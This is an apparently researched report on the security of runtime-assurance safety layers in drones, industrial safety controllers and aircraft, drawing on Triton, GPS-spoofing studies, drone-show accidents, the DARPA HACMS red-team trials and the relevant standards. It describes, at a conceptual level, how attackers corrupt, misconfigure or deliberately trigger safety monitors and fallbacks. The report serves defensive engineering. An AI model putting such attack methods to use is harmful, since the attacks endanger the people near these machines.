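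Several devices can also agree with each other because they share the same false data. Al-Eryani tested a trust score that rates each of five software agents by how well its reports match what the others expect. This worked when one agent was simply wrong, and its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. When an attacker falsified the measurements, the agents all reasoned correctly from false data, so their reports still matched. No agent's score fell below 0.48, even as the network became unsafe. A group of drones that check each other's positions would have the same problem if they all received the same counterfeit satellite signal.

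Runtime assurance copes better with an attacker who changes the real situation but leaves the measurements alone. Someone with many phones could overload a cell with genuine traffic, but the phones would still report accurate measurements, so the monitor could hand control to the backup in time. In a simulation, the network stayed safe when the attacker added up to 2 connections per time step to one cell, but not at 5. The monitor intervened correctly in both cases, but the backup controller could not relieve the cell quickly enough at the higher load. Engineers can fix this with a stronger backup or an earlier handover, as they would for a drone in stronger wind.

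## How can an attacker turn the safety layer to harm?

The monitor and the backup controller can take a machine away from whoever is running it. An attacker has four ways to exploit that power or its limits:

1. Corrupt the safety layer, so that it does nothing in an emergency or acts when there is none.
2. Send it orders that it has to accept, such as a software update, new limits or an override.
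3. Trick an intact safety layer into using its fallback.
4. Do damage that no safety rule forbids.

### Triton

In 2017, malware reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers are separate from the computers that run the process, and they start a safe shutdown in an emergency. This is a form of runtime assurance in which the ordinary control system is the primary controller, the safety controllers are the monitor, and the shutdown is the fallback.

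The attackers moved through the company's office and plant networks until they reached the safety controllers, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Their malware, usually called Triton, targeted one model of Schneider Electric's Triconex controller. It altered the controller's built-in software in working memory, so attestation at start-up would not have revealed the change. CISA's *HatMan* (2017), which uses another name for the same malware, explains that this alteration let the attackers read and change the controller's memory and run new code on it whenever they liked.

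Disabling a plant's shutdown system does damage only if an emergency follows, so the attacker must cause one or wait for one. Until then the plant can run normally, and its operators may not know they have lost their protection. The FBI warns of physical destruction and deaths if a plant enters an unsafe state while an attacker controls its safety system.

The attack failed because the malware contained bugs. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly and shut the plant down, and the investigation uncovered the intruders. The controllers were right to use the fallback when something was wrong inside the safety layer itself. But they had detected a programming mistake that a more careful attacker might have avoided. The attackers later broke into a file server at the plant to find out how the plant had responded. The US government attributes the malware to a research institute controlled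 by the Russian government.

The sources disagree about whether Triton needed a flaw in the product. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by an industrial security company, found that Triton used no inherent vulnerability. The FBI describes a vulnerability that Schneider Electric fixed in June 2018. Both could be right if they refer to different steps of the attack. Engineers must be able to load new safety logic onto a controller, so malware can do the same without exploiting a flaw, but altering the software underneath that logic may require one.

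A patch fixes the flaw but does not protect the legitimate way in. For that, the FBI recommends an isolated network for the safety system, locked cabinets, and a one-way gateway that lets data out but not in. It also recommends strict control of the physical key that puts a controller into "program" mode. Both the FBI and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advise plants to show operators an alarm whenever the key is in that position. A remote attacker cannot turn the key, but it gives no protection if an engineer leaves it in program mode.

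### Orders that the safety layer accepts

Someone must be able to update a drone's monitor and set its fence, and an attacker who takes over the ground station or the update server may gain the same powers. A malicious update can replace the monitor. Changing a limit is harder to notice, because it leaves the software intact. If an attacker moves the stored fence 18 metres outward, the monitor still hands over to the backup 13.7 metres from the stored fence and the backup brakes correctly, but the drone stops up to 18 metres beyond the real fence.

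An accident at a 2024 holiday drone show in Florida shows how serious a wrong limit can be. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) summarises the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The flight area was 59 feet (18 metres) out of place, which brought the drones closer to the spectators, and the pilot had not updated the geofence before take-off. One drone reached 66 miles per hour, fast enough to cover 59 feet in about 0.6 seconds, before it crossed the fence. It hit a seven-year-old boy at about 45 miles per hour, and he needed open-heart surgery. Nobody attacked this show, but someone with access to the settings could have misplaced the flight area and the fence deliberately.

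Some designs also let the ground station overrule the drone. The Technology Innovation Institute's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* describes a fleet design with three levels of authority. Each drone checks itself, and a more capable "fog drone" combines reports from the drones around it. The ground station can override both, especially when they can't recover from a problem on their own.

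A drone has only its own sensor data and stored rules, while operators at the ground station can see that forty drones are drifting the same way or that a rescue helicopter needs the airspace. They may also notice that a drone's monitor is wrong. If false satellite signals make the monitor wrongly detect that the drone has left its geofence, the operator may be the only one who can stop an unnecessary emergency landing.

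But the override also gives a compromised ground station control over every drone in the fleet. An attacker there could already send stealthy commands, and with the override could also overrule the checks meant to stop harmful ones. The institute's alarm system makes this worse, because drones report the most serious problems directly to the ground station, which the attacker may already control. The system grades problems from SIL-A, such as a minor calibration error in one drone, to SIL-D, such as a cyberattack on the control system of the whole swarm. (SIL stands for "safety integrity level", which in industrial standards describes how reliable a safety function must be, not how serious a problem is.)

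*The Zero Trust Autonomous Systems Platform (ZTASP)*, from the Technology Innovation Institute, describes a later platform with more protection. Devices must prove their identity and the state of their software before they exchange data. Commands carry signatures, and the safety layer on each drone enforces its own rules on them. A second ground station in another location can take over if the first fails. These measures help against broken equipment and forged commands but do much less against a dishonest operator at an approved station. The standby station also gives an attacker a second place to break in.

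Allowing the ground station only to make a drone more cautious during flight would preserve much of the benefit of central control. The station could order the drone to slow down or land, but it could not enlarge the fence or switch off the monitor. Loosening a limit would require physical access to the drone or approval from both ground stations. The drawback is that an operator could no longer rescue a drone whose monitor was faulty.

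Tighter limits need a check too. Suppose the drone is flying at 10 m/s and an attacker moves the fence to 5 metres in front of it. The drone needs 13.7 metres to stop, so it will cross the new fence and trigger whatever response the designers have set for a breach. The monitor should accept a new fence only if the drone is inside the recoverable set for that fence.

### Learned detectors in the safety layer

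The fleet design also puts machine learning inside the safety layer. On each drone, learned detectors monitor telemetry, operating system activity and communications for anomalies, and a decision engine rates the problem and chooses a response. The Technology Innovation Institute cites Sha's 2001 article and describes secure runtime assurance as a complex system overseen by a "more straightforward and deterministic" one. A learned detector is neither simple nor easy to verify, so the design departs from Sha's principle even though the institute appeals to it.

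The best argument for learned detectors is that nobody can write an inequality for "this drone contains malware". An intruder may leave traces in thousands of small events long before the drone moves dangerously, and a trained model might recognise the pattern, which a distance check can't do.

Even a good detector can raise many false alarms. Suppose it checks a drone once a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000. A 20-minute flight includes 1,200 checks, so the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰, or about 11%, if the errors are independent. A fleet of 50 drones making this flight would average six false alarms. An attacker with a copy of the detector can look for behaviour that it misses, or for harmless events that trigger it.

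The detector can still be useful if it cannot relax a safety rule. It could prompt the drone to slow down or return early, while a simple monitor kept the drone inside the fence regardless of what the detector reported or missed. The institute's later platform partly follows this approach by treating AI suggestions as untrusted until they pass cross-checks, such as agreement between several sensors. But a detector that can only add caution can still cause unnecessary fallbacks, which some attackers want.

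### Provoking the fallback

Many anti-drone systems jam a drone's radio or satellite signals to trigger its failsafe, the fallback for a lost signal, which makes it hover or land. Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Tractor Beam*, point out that this leaves a drone carrying explosives inside the area the defenders want to protect. They therefore studied whether false satellite signals could steer a drone away, and found that the method they needed depended largely on the drone's failsafe.

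They analysed four consumer drones and tested their methods in field experiments and simulations:

| Drone | After losing reliable satellite data | When a signal returns | Error in the direction of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | Hovers without satellite data | Hovers using the new signal | Under 20° |
| DJI Phantom 4 | Hovers without satellite data | Hovers using the new signal | Under 3° |
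| Parrot Bebop 2 | Hovers | Resumes its route | Under 10° |
| 3DR Solo | Hovers without satellite data | Stays in its failsafe | Under 9° |

The DJI drones accepted any satellite signal that looked usable, including a false one. The researchers could push a hovering drone in a chosen direction by moving the false position. Accepting a signal when reception returns makes sense for handling faults, because drones often lose satellite reception briefly between tall buildings. The designers had not considered that the returning signal might come from an attacker.

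Every 100 milliseconds, the Solo, by contrast, compared the speed given by satellite signals with the speed it expected from its motion sensors, and it entered its failsafe after more than ten errors. After that, false satellite signals had no effect on it. To steer the Solo, the researchers therefore had to keep the false data plausible enough not to trigger the failsafe.

An attacker can also exploit a safety rule directly. Noh and colleagues describe a 2015 demonstration in which Huang and Yang gave a DJI drone a false position inside a no-fly zone, which made it follow its safety rule and land.

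These results don't establish how current drones behave. Manufacturers can change a failsafe with a software update, and a drone that also uses a camera to track the ground might detect that its satellite position is false. Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues later ran experiments on this question for *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, because little was known about how satellite data interacts with a real drone's software, cameras and other navigation aids. Buyers would have to test each model and retest it after major updates.

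Stopping a machine can take much less skill than steering it. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Stopping is usually the safest response to something a car can't interpret, but it let anyone with a cone block a street. Similarly, if one second of interference triggers a fallback that makes a drone hover for a minute, an attacker who transmits for one second every minute can keep it hovering until its battery runs low.

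### When the fallback is dangerous

On 14 July 2023, 500 drones took off for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne, and 427 ended up in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) found that wind was the cause (RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft). The drones could handle winds of up to 8 m/s. Twenty seconds after the launch command, the wind had reached 9.9 m/s, and over the harbour it rose to 18.5 m/s. The ground station displayed the wind speed but gave no alarm, and neither pilot knew about the display.

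The investigators considered whether there had been an attack and found no sign of one. The drones' reported positions matched security camera footage, which ruled out false satellite signals. Every recorded command and mode change came from the pilot or the drones' own logic.

The drones had several fallbacks, and each was dangerous in these conditions:

| Fallback | What the drone does | Problem |
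|---|---|---|
| Loiter | Holds its position and height | The motors were too weak for the wind |
| Return to launch | Flies back to the start | The drones could not detect each other, so a mass return would probably have caused collisions |
| Land | Descends where it is | There was water below |
| Motor shutdown, if a drone stays outside the geofence | Falls | Nobody controls where it comes down |

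The pilot ordered the swarm to loiter. To hold position in strong wind, a drone has to tilt into the wind, and the manufacturer found that drones had tilted by up to 53 degrees with their motors at full power. At that angle, only cos 53°, or about 60%, of the thrust points upward, so a drone needs thrust of about 1.7 times its weight to keep its height. Drifting with the wind at a constant height would have taken less thrust but carried the drones out of the show area.

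The ATSB's summary attributes most of the losses to failsafe modes, but its account of the recorded data has most drones still in loiter when the ground station lost contact, and descending for lack of lift. Lack of lift fits the recordings better, but the manufacturer's flight logs came only from drones that had stayed out of the water, so nobody can be certain what the others did in their last seconds. In either case, no available fallback could have saved most of the swarm once it was in that wind, so the safety layer had to act before the drones moved over the harbour.

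The official findings on the Melbourne show support a simple alarm. Set at 8 m/s, it would have warned the pilots while the swarm was still above its launch site, and the investigators recommended that the manufacturer add one. The Technology Innovation Institute instead uses the show, with early press figures, to argue for machine learning and more complex safety protocols.

A second show failed in Sydney on 25 May 2026, when 89 drones came down. According to DroneXL (2026), 83 fell into the water and six onto the boardwalk. The operator, Skymagic, told LBC (2026) that drones had begun failsafe landings because of "compromised positional accuracy". In a fuller statement quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*, it blamed an unexpected change in radio frequency after take-off. The pilots stopped the fleet in the air and then sent the unaffected drones home. The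 cause is still provisional because ATSB (2026) expects to publish its final report in the last quarter of the year.

Skymagic suspected no foul play but was still investigating all possibilities. Man of Many's *RIP to the 89 Vivid Drones That Plunged Into Sydney Harbour* reports that the head of the state's tourism agency said there had been no deliberate interference. If Skymagic's account is right, the fallback worked as designed and still dropped drones near people. A harbour worker said some landed within metres of his colleagues. Jamming can also make a drone's position inaccurate, so an attacker might cause the same result deliberately.

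Nobody was hurt in either city, in large part because of exclusion zones. The Melbourne operator had based the size of its zone on the show's height and the drones' top speed. A delivery drone flying over streets has no such zone, and an attacker who can trigger its landing can choose what it lands on.

### What better fallbacks and locks cost

Designers can give an attacker less to gain by grading the fallback. A delivery drone might respond to a growing problem in these steps:

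1. Slow down and continue.
2. Hover, using only trusted sensors.
3. Fly to a landing site that someone checked before take-off.
4. Land on the spot.
5. Shut down the motors, if flying on would be more dangerous than falling.

A brief disturbance then interrupts the flight for a few seconds instead of ending it. But each step adds code to the trusted base and needs its own recoverable set. The third step also needs energy and a reliable position. If the nearest site may be 500 metres away and the drone flies there at 5 m/s, it must keep 100 seconds of battery in reserve throughout the flight. An attacker who has falsified the drone's position may prevent it from finding the site, so designers need to set a time limit after which the drone moves on to the next step.

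Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, two robotics professors, go further in ScienceAlert. They want an autonomous aircraft to be able, at any point in its flight, to recognise people, vehicles and buildings below it, choose the least risky landing place and guide itself there. That would make forced landings over a city much safer, but it would also put complex perception software into the backup controller, which Sha wanted to keep simple. A list of checked landing sites is easier to verify, but it restricts the drone to routes with enough sites, and a site that was empty in the morning may be full of people in the afternoon.

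Limits on switching back to the primary controller give it fewer chances to do harm if it is corrupt. Suppose it can misbehave for two seconds before the monitor intervenes, and the backup then keeps control for at least 60 seconds. The corrupt controller is in charge only about 3% of the time, and a maximum of three returns per flight would limit it further. A latch that allows no return is stricter still. These limits reduce availability, because every false alarm takes the primary controller out of use for at least a minute or for the rest of the mission.

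The 3DR Solo also shows that a drone must be able to stay in a latched fallback safely. The Solo stopped using satellite data, so the attacker could no longer steer it, but a drone that hovers without measuring its position can drift with the wind. In a 5 m/s wind, it could reach a fence 100 metres away in about 20 seconds. A latched drone therefore needs another way to measure its position, or has to land soon.

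Locking the settings protects against remote attempts to change the limits. A drone could have a physical switch that write-protects the fence and the monitor's software, much like the key on the Triconex controllers. After the Orlando accident, the show's operator introduced locked flight settings, according to FOX 35 Orlando. It also began to require an independent check of the settings, which matters just as much because a lock also keeps an incorrect fence in place.

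Locks slow the crew down, often when it has the least time. On the afternoon of the Melbourne show, the pilot found a boat's mast in the swarm's path and had to move the flight route. The ATSB reports that this took 18 of the last 30 minutes before launch, partly because the pilot had never done it before and needed help by telephone. If the change had also required a key or a second person's approval, the crew might have had to cancel the show. People under that kind of pressure are tempted to leave the settings unlocked, so an alarm for an open lock is worth having on a drone as well.

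### Harm that breaks no safety rule

None of these measures helps if the attacker can achieve their goal while keeping the machine safe. In 2015, a protester used a drone to put radioactive material on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office (Noh et al.). The drone didn't have to malfunction or hit anyone. Malware on a delivery drone could spy, waste the battery or take the parcel to another address without crossing a fence or hitting anything.

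Designers can add rules about the mission, but some are easier to enforce than others. A monitor can enforce "never cross the fence" because a drone that breaks this rule does so at a definite moment. "Deliver the parcel eventually" has no such moment, since a drone that is circling might still deliver the parcel later. Adding a deadline makes the rule enforceable.

If the delivery is 3 kilometres away and the drone flies at 10 m/s, the trip should take 300 seconds. If the designers set a limit of 360 seconds, malware can add up to 600 metres of detour without exceeding it. But a headwind of 2 m/s would lengthen an uncompromised flight to 375 seconds, and the monitor would abort it. A longer limit would allow for the wind, but it would also let malware take longer detours. The designers could also confine the drone to a narrow corridor, but this would prevent legitimate detours, such as one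 around a crane, along with most of those malware could take.

Spying is harder to prevent, because it depends on what information leaves the drone, and a spying drone can follow exactly the same path as an uncompromised one. The monitor could cut power to the camera except at the delivery site, but many drones need their cameras to avoid obstacles. It could instead block everything on the radio link except short status messages, which are too small to carry video. The operator would then lose the live picture, and malware could still store its recordings until after landing.

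Mission rules also give an attacker more ways to trigger a fallback. If the drone responds to a missed deadline by landing wherever it is, an attacker can bring down the parcel by delaying the drone. Breaking a mission rule should therefore trigger a milder response, such as returning home, than breaking a safety rule does.

The monitor also needs the mission details, which usually come from the ground station. If an attacker there changes the delivery address, the monitor will enforce the wrong one. The system that takes the customer's order could sign the address separately, so that the ground station could not change it alone. The company would then have to go back to the ordering system to redirect a parcel in flight, even if the customer asked for it to go next door.

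## What have trials on real vehicles shown, and what do the rules require?

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers who built a defence also chose the attacks on it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, instead hired a "red team" of outside professional penetration testers for its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The team was hired to try to break into a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird. The Little Bird is a full-sized helicopter, 32 feet (10 metres) long, that can fly itself but carries a safety pilot during tests.

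### A helicopter compromised within an hour

The red team broke into the Little Bird helicopter in 2013, although Boeing's engineers had been confident it was immune to cyberattacks, according to DARPA's undated case study *HACMS*. According to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, the team needed less than an hour and got in through configuration and memory errors in components from other suppliers. The testers could then have crashed the helicopter or diverted it anywhere they chose, Klein, Andronick and colleagues write in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. The quadcopter was even easier to break into, partly because its radio link was unencrypted.

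Each aircraft had a flight computer, which read the sensors and controlled the motors or rotors, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and ran the camera. On the Little Bird, the mission software was a single program of 87,000 lines running on Linux. An attacker who broke into any part of it gained control of all of it, and from there the red team easily reached the flight computer.

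### Rebuilding it around seL4

The HACMS researchers rebuilt the mission computer on seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines. Machine-checked proofs show that the kernel's code matches its specification, and that no component can gain more access or change more data than the designers' policy allows. Another proof shows that components can't read each other's data without permission, although it doesn't cover what a program could infer from timing.

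Klein and colleagues describe the conversion in four steps, slightly simplified from the real project:

1. Engineers moved the whole mission program, including Linux, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, because everything was still in one compartment.
2. They split the program among several virtual machines and allowed only narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the most critical parts, such as communication and cryptography, as small programs that run directly on seL4. They used Ivory, a programming language that rules out common memory errors. The camera software stayed on Linux in its own virtual machine.
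4. They analysed what an attacker in each compartment could still do.

Boeing's own engineers did most of this work, which suggests that other manufacturers could do it too. The helicopter was not fully verified, because its flight computer still ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the flight computer could be reached from outside only through the mission computer.

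Klein and colleagues describe a more limited guarantee than DARPA, which writes that the design "mathematically guaranteed" that attackers would stay in their compartment. Klein's team had proofs for the kernel and for much of its configuration, but the proof for the program that sets up the compartments at start-up covered a model of that program, not its code. The argument connecting these proofs to the security of the whole aircraft was still informal.

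The camera compartment was the weakest part, and Klein and colleagues expected it to contain vulnerabilities. An attacker there could still send false data to the software that manages the mission. According to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), the camera can guide the helicopter by locking on to a point on the ground and calculating its coordinates, and the helicopter then circles that point. Isolation doesn't verify the coordinates, so the mission software has to check them.

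### The attacks on the rebuilt helicopter

The red team had all the design documents, source code and compiled programs, and could read all external communication. It still failed to break in from outside during the six weeks DARPA gave it. The researchers then gave the team administrator rights inside the camera compartment, as if an earlier attack had succeeded there, but the team could not get out of the compartment.

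In February 2017 the Little Bird flew a mission near Mesa, Arizona, under attack. The flight tests included two routes into the aircraft:

- **The maintenance socket.** Crews normally plug a USB drive into the mission computer to record flight data. A compromised device in that socket injected a virus, which tried to spread from the recording software to the rest of the mission computer and disable the camera.
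- **The camera software.** Malicious code, standing in for code planted by a supplier, tried to change the helicopter's waypoints and send it into simulated prohibited airspace.

Neither attack achieved its aim. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that some subsystems were compromised, but the helicopter flew its course and the safety pilot (DARPA mentions two test pilots) never touched the controls. The red team found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, it concluded that the two prototypes withstood most kinds of attack unusually well, even compared with hardened systems already in service.

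Six weeks of failed attacks are strong evidence that the rebuilt helicopter was much harder to break into than the original, but they can't distinguish a helicopter that would take a year to compromise from one that nobody could compromise. If a team this skilled needed a week on average to find a way in, and was equally likely to find it in any week, the chance of it finding nothing in six weeks would be e^(−6), or about 0.25%. If it needed a year on average, the chance would be e^(−6/52), or about 89%.

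The researchers also excluded radio jamming and attempts to overwhelm the receiver with messages, and they assumed that the encryption was strong. They treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would destroy the aircraft, because they thought it wrong to limit in advance what a military user may do. An attacker who took over an authorised user's identity would therefore have succeeded. Amorim and colleagues tried to close this gap by adding command checks to the HACMS approach.

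The Little Bird accepts commands under a NATO protocol that gives ground stations different levels of control, so one station may steer the camera while another may change the route. Cofer and colleagues used a software tool to verify that the aircraft would not act on a message from a station whose level was too low. Checking the station's level extends the first step of command verification, which is checking the sender, but it does not predict what the command will do.

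HACMS is much stronger evidence for isolation than for a monitor with a backup controller. Isolation, authentication and safer code provided the protection, and Klein and colleagues mention runtime monitors only as components that others might add later. The backup controller in these flights was the safety pilot, who could switch off the autonomous system and take over. If the camera attack had changed the waypoints, the pilot would have been the last defence against entering the prohibited airspace, but the pilot had no reason to intervene during the trial.

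### Public trials and successor programmes

DARPA later let a much larger group of attackers try to hack the quadcopter at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how attackers got into an ordinary version through a flaw in its camera, overwrote the encryption keys and flew it back to their own base. Nobody at the conference broke the HACMS version. DARPA says nobody has hacked the system since, but a public challenge is hard to judge without knowing how many skilled people tried and for how long.

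DARPA says it has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. The contractor that led the aircraft work, now called Collins Aerospace, later led CASE, a project that aimed to design resilience into systems from the start (seL4 Foundation's *Thank you Collins, Bronze sponsor of the seL4 Summit 2025*). It also leads a team in PROVERS, a DARPA programme to make formal verification usable by ordinary software engineers. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported that this team had completed its first integration of seL4 with the company's mission software for drones. Collins Aerospace (2024) presented plans that included demonstrations on drones that the US Army launches from aircraft.

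DARPA is also trying to move the tools from research into service. Through its Resilient Software Systems Capstone, it shares the cost of projects lasting about 24 months on military systems already in use. The Air Force chose the MQ-9, a large military drone, partly because it and DARPA expected lower technical and organisational barriers with that aircraft. This is a sensible place to start, but success on the MQ-9 would be weaker evidence that the tools can be adopted where those barriers are higher.

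The Accelerator, a smaller scheme announced by the U.S. Department of Defense in *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DoD Cybersecurity* (2025), could produce more useful evidence. According to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, a red team will assess each system before and after engineers apply the tools. The comparison should show how much security the tools add and how much work they take. These documents describe goals and methods, so they should not count as further successful trials.

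### Comparing the evidence

HACMS combined proofs with red-team testing, which compensate for each other's weaknesses. A proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of, but it can't establish that a particular helicopter meets those assumptions. A red team can look for assumptions the designers got wrong, although it can try only a limited number of attacks. Klein and colleagues gave their attackers full access so that they could look for such mistakes.

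The evidence for runtime assurance as a whole is spread across several kinds of test:

| Kind of evidence | Example | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Black-Box Simplex stays safe whatever its two controllers do | Whether the real machine meets the assumptions |
| Simulation | Fifteen F-16s cross a circle without a near collision | Wind, sensor errors and computing time |
| Laboratory hardware | Abdi's bench-mounted helicopter survives code that switches off its rotors | Flight outdoors |
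| Flight without attackers | Auto GCAS saves unconscious pilots | Deliberate deception or tampering |
| Flight under the designers' own attacks | Chen's quadcopter recovers from code that starves its backup | Attacks the designers did not consider |
| Flight under a red team's attacks | The Little Bird keeps to its course | Performance of an automatic monitor and backup |

The systems in the table are not ranked. Auto GCAS has better evidence than any other monitor and backup there because it has worked in real emergencies, but neither those emergencies nor the F-16 simulations involved an opponent. The proof behind the simulated F-16s does, however, allow for malicious controllers.

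Chen's indoor flights come closest to testing the whole combination on a real drone, but the researchers selected the attacks themselves, and the monitor had no recoverable set. An obvious next experiment is to put a proper switching rule on a drone like the one in HACMS and give a red team control of the primary controller, full documentation and several weeks. The testers would try to push the drone across its fence, delay the backup or trigger needless landings. The published evidence seems to include no such trial, although it would test the claim that matters most for this use of runtime assurance.

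Proofs need similarly careful interpretation. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by NASA researchers, uses a model to calculate how often a drone's sensors must take measurements for the switch to happen in time. It explicitly leaves aside the many difficulties of deploying the method in an industrial system. An engineer can use the result to identify a sensor that is too slow, but not to determine whether malware can slow it further.

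Developers' statements that a system is ready should be considered separately from trial results. The Technology Innovation Institute says it designed its fleet platform for real-world complexity instead of controlled laboratory conditions, and that critical functions remain protected even if one subsystem is compromised. It plans to move from a pilot deployment to full operations in phases. The institute supports its claims about the design with scenarios, such as drones helping after an earthquake, and not with trial results.

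### What aviation standards ask of a monitor

The main technical standard for runtime assurance in aircraft is F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM. Its original title referred to unmanned aircraft, but the title of the current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems in general. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, have explained the reasoning behind a revision.

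F3269 lets designers use runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. For example, they could equip a drone with off-the-shelf software that was not developed to aerospace standards. In return, they must determine the safe boundaries and what the protection covers. Under the ASTM requirement, the monitor and the rest of the protective system must meet a "design assurance level" set by a safety assessment. The worse the consequences of a failure, the more rigorous the development must be, so a monitor for a drone above a crowd would normally need a higher level than one for a drone above an empty field.

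This gives the monitor a sound basis against faults, but a design assurance level describes how carefully engineers developed and checked a component, not how well it resists attack. A carefully developed monitor can still fail if an intruder can overwrite its memory. A catalogue entry for the ASTM standard lists "security" as a keyword, but the standard's stated starting point is an unassured function rather than a corrupted one. Designers who want protection against attackers should therefore analyse the security of the trusted base separately.

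NASA has also published guidelines on runtime assurance. The proof by its researchers assumes that the monitor is fast enough and the backup is trustworthy, so it would no longer hold if an attack compromised either one.

Certification authorities usually handle deliberate tampering with aircraft separately from safety. RTCA's DO-326A, an industry guidance document, describes an airworthiness security process that runs alongside the safety assessment. How much of this applies to a small delivery drone depends on how the authority approves the drone. Splitting the work makes sense because safety and security engineers need different skills, but someone still has to check that the two analyses use the same trusted base.

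### Command links in space

NASA's rules for spacecraft are much more explicit about attackers. Its *Space System Protection Standard* (2022) sets six requirements to protect missions against "purposeful threats". The standard applies to all NASA programmes, though projects can adapt the requirements with formal approval.

NASA requires projects to encrypt commands all the way from the operations centre to the spacecraft, using cryptography that meets a US federal standard. It cites past incidents on civil missions and experiments on spacecraft at the end of their lives, which showed that craft without encryption or authentication were particularly vulnerable. It recommends using both where possible. Missions should also protect the process that generates commands, because an attacker could alter a command before it is encrypted.

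The standard covers the first steps of command verification well, but it doesn't require a spacecraft to predict what a command will do. Some commands, which NASA calls "hardware commands", go straight to a particular component and take effect on receipt, without passing through the flight software. This makes them useful when that software has crashed, but it also means that a monitor running as part of the software can't check them, so the protection on the link may be the only safeguard. NASA tells projects to keep sensitive details of these commands confidential.

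Spacecraft that depend on outside navigation signals must withstand both temporary interference and a complete loss of the signals. NASA suggests comparing the signals with a model of the orbit or with other measurements, and testing how the navigation software responds to invalid data. Projects should also consider checking that the spacecraft doesn't enter an unacceptable mode when signals change or disappear. This is also good advice for drones, because false satellite signals could easily steer some consumer models once they had entered their fallback mode.

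### The European Machinery Regulation

European law will soon make protection against tampering a general safety requirement for machines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) applies from 20 January 2027, a date that lawmakers corrected from 14 January, as IBF Solutions notes. In the consolidated text of 29 May 2026, manufacturers have to do the following, among other things:

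- Identify the software and data that are critical for safety, and protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption".
- Make sure that connecting another device, directly or remotely, doesn't create a hazard.
- Build the machine so that it can identify its safety software and collect evidence of changes to software or settings, whether legitimate or not.
- Design control systems to withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties".
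- Keep machines whose behaviour can evolve by itself within their defined task and movement space.

A factory robot with a monitor, write-protected limits and attestation would largely meet these requirements. The last requirement is similar to a geofence for robots, although manufacturers can choose how to enforce it.

The word "foreseeable" is hard to interpret. After Triton, a manufacturer can hardly claim that nobody would attack a safety controller. Sensor spoofing is probably foreseeable for many machines too, but if a machine has too few independent sensors, no monitor can guarantee safety without sometimes stopping the machine unnecessarily. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the regulation says the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. A more precise answer may come from prEN 50742, a standard that was still in development when the certification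 company Nemko described it in *EU Machinery Regulation*.

The regulation doesn't cover the delivery drone. It excludes means of transport by air and machines designed specially for military or police use, so the Little Bird would be outside it too. Civil drones come under a separate EU aviation regulation. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both regulations and the AI Act. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now be part of the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers of a robot with a learned safety function will therefore find most of the technical rules for that function there.

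### When safety and security rules conflict

Safety and security engineers often want the same things, such as a small trusted base, locked settings and a record of which software is running. They disagree most sharply about software changes. A security engineer wants to fix a flaw as soon as someone finds it, while a safety engineer wants to keep software that has passed its checks exactly as it is.

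Under a runtime assurance design, a manufacturer can quickly fix a flaw in a drone's route planner because the safety case doesn't depend on the planner. If the flaw is in the backup controller, the manufacturer must show that the new version also meets its design assurance level. Until then, the manufacturer can ground the fleet, keep flying with a known flaw, or keep attackers from reaching the flaw, for instance by closing a network connection the drone doesn't need. The third option is often the best, but it works only if attackers have no other way to reach the flaw.

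Cofer and colleagues name certification as one reason why embedded software is hard to patch, and their solution was to prevent the flaws that would need patching. Proofs reduce the number of patches but make each change more work, since engineers may have to redo part of the proof after changing the software or the processor. When Klein and colleagues wrote their paper, seL4 ran on six processor architectures, but the proof was complete from specification to machine code on only one. DARPA hopes that its Capstone projects will also shorten the approval process for military software, which would address the conflict between certification and patching more directly.

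The European rules for machinery do not treat every patch as a "substantial modification". The term means, roughly, a change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that makes new protective measures necessary. An ordinary security update from the manufacturer should not meet this definition, but an emergency fix by a factory's own engineers might if it changed how the robot stops. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to plan for updates to the safety layer before they sell the machine.

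Strong command protection can also lock out a spacecraft's owner, along with any attacker, if the spacecraft loses its encryption keys after a fault. NASA accepts a backup command link with authentication but no encryption, explaining that missions must balance control over commands against the ability to recover the spacecraft. Missions more than 2 million kilometres from Earth may relax protection on the space link further if that protection would seriously hamper operations and the threat is low. A drone flying over a city could not justify this further relaxation, because an attacker needs only a nearby transmitter.

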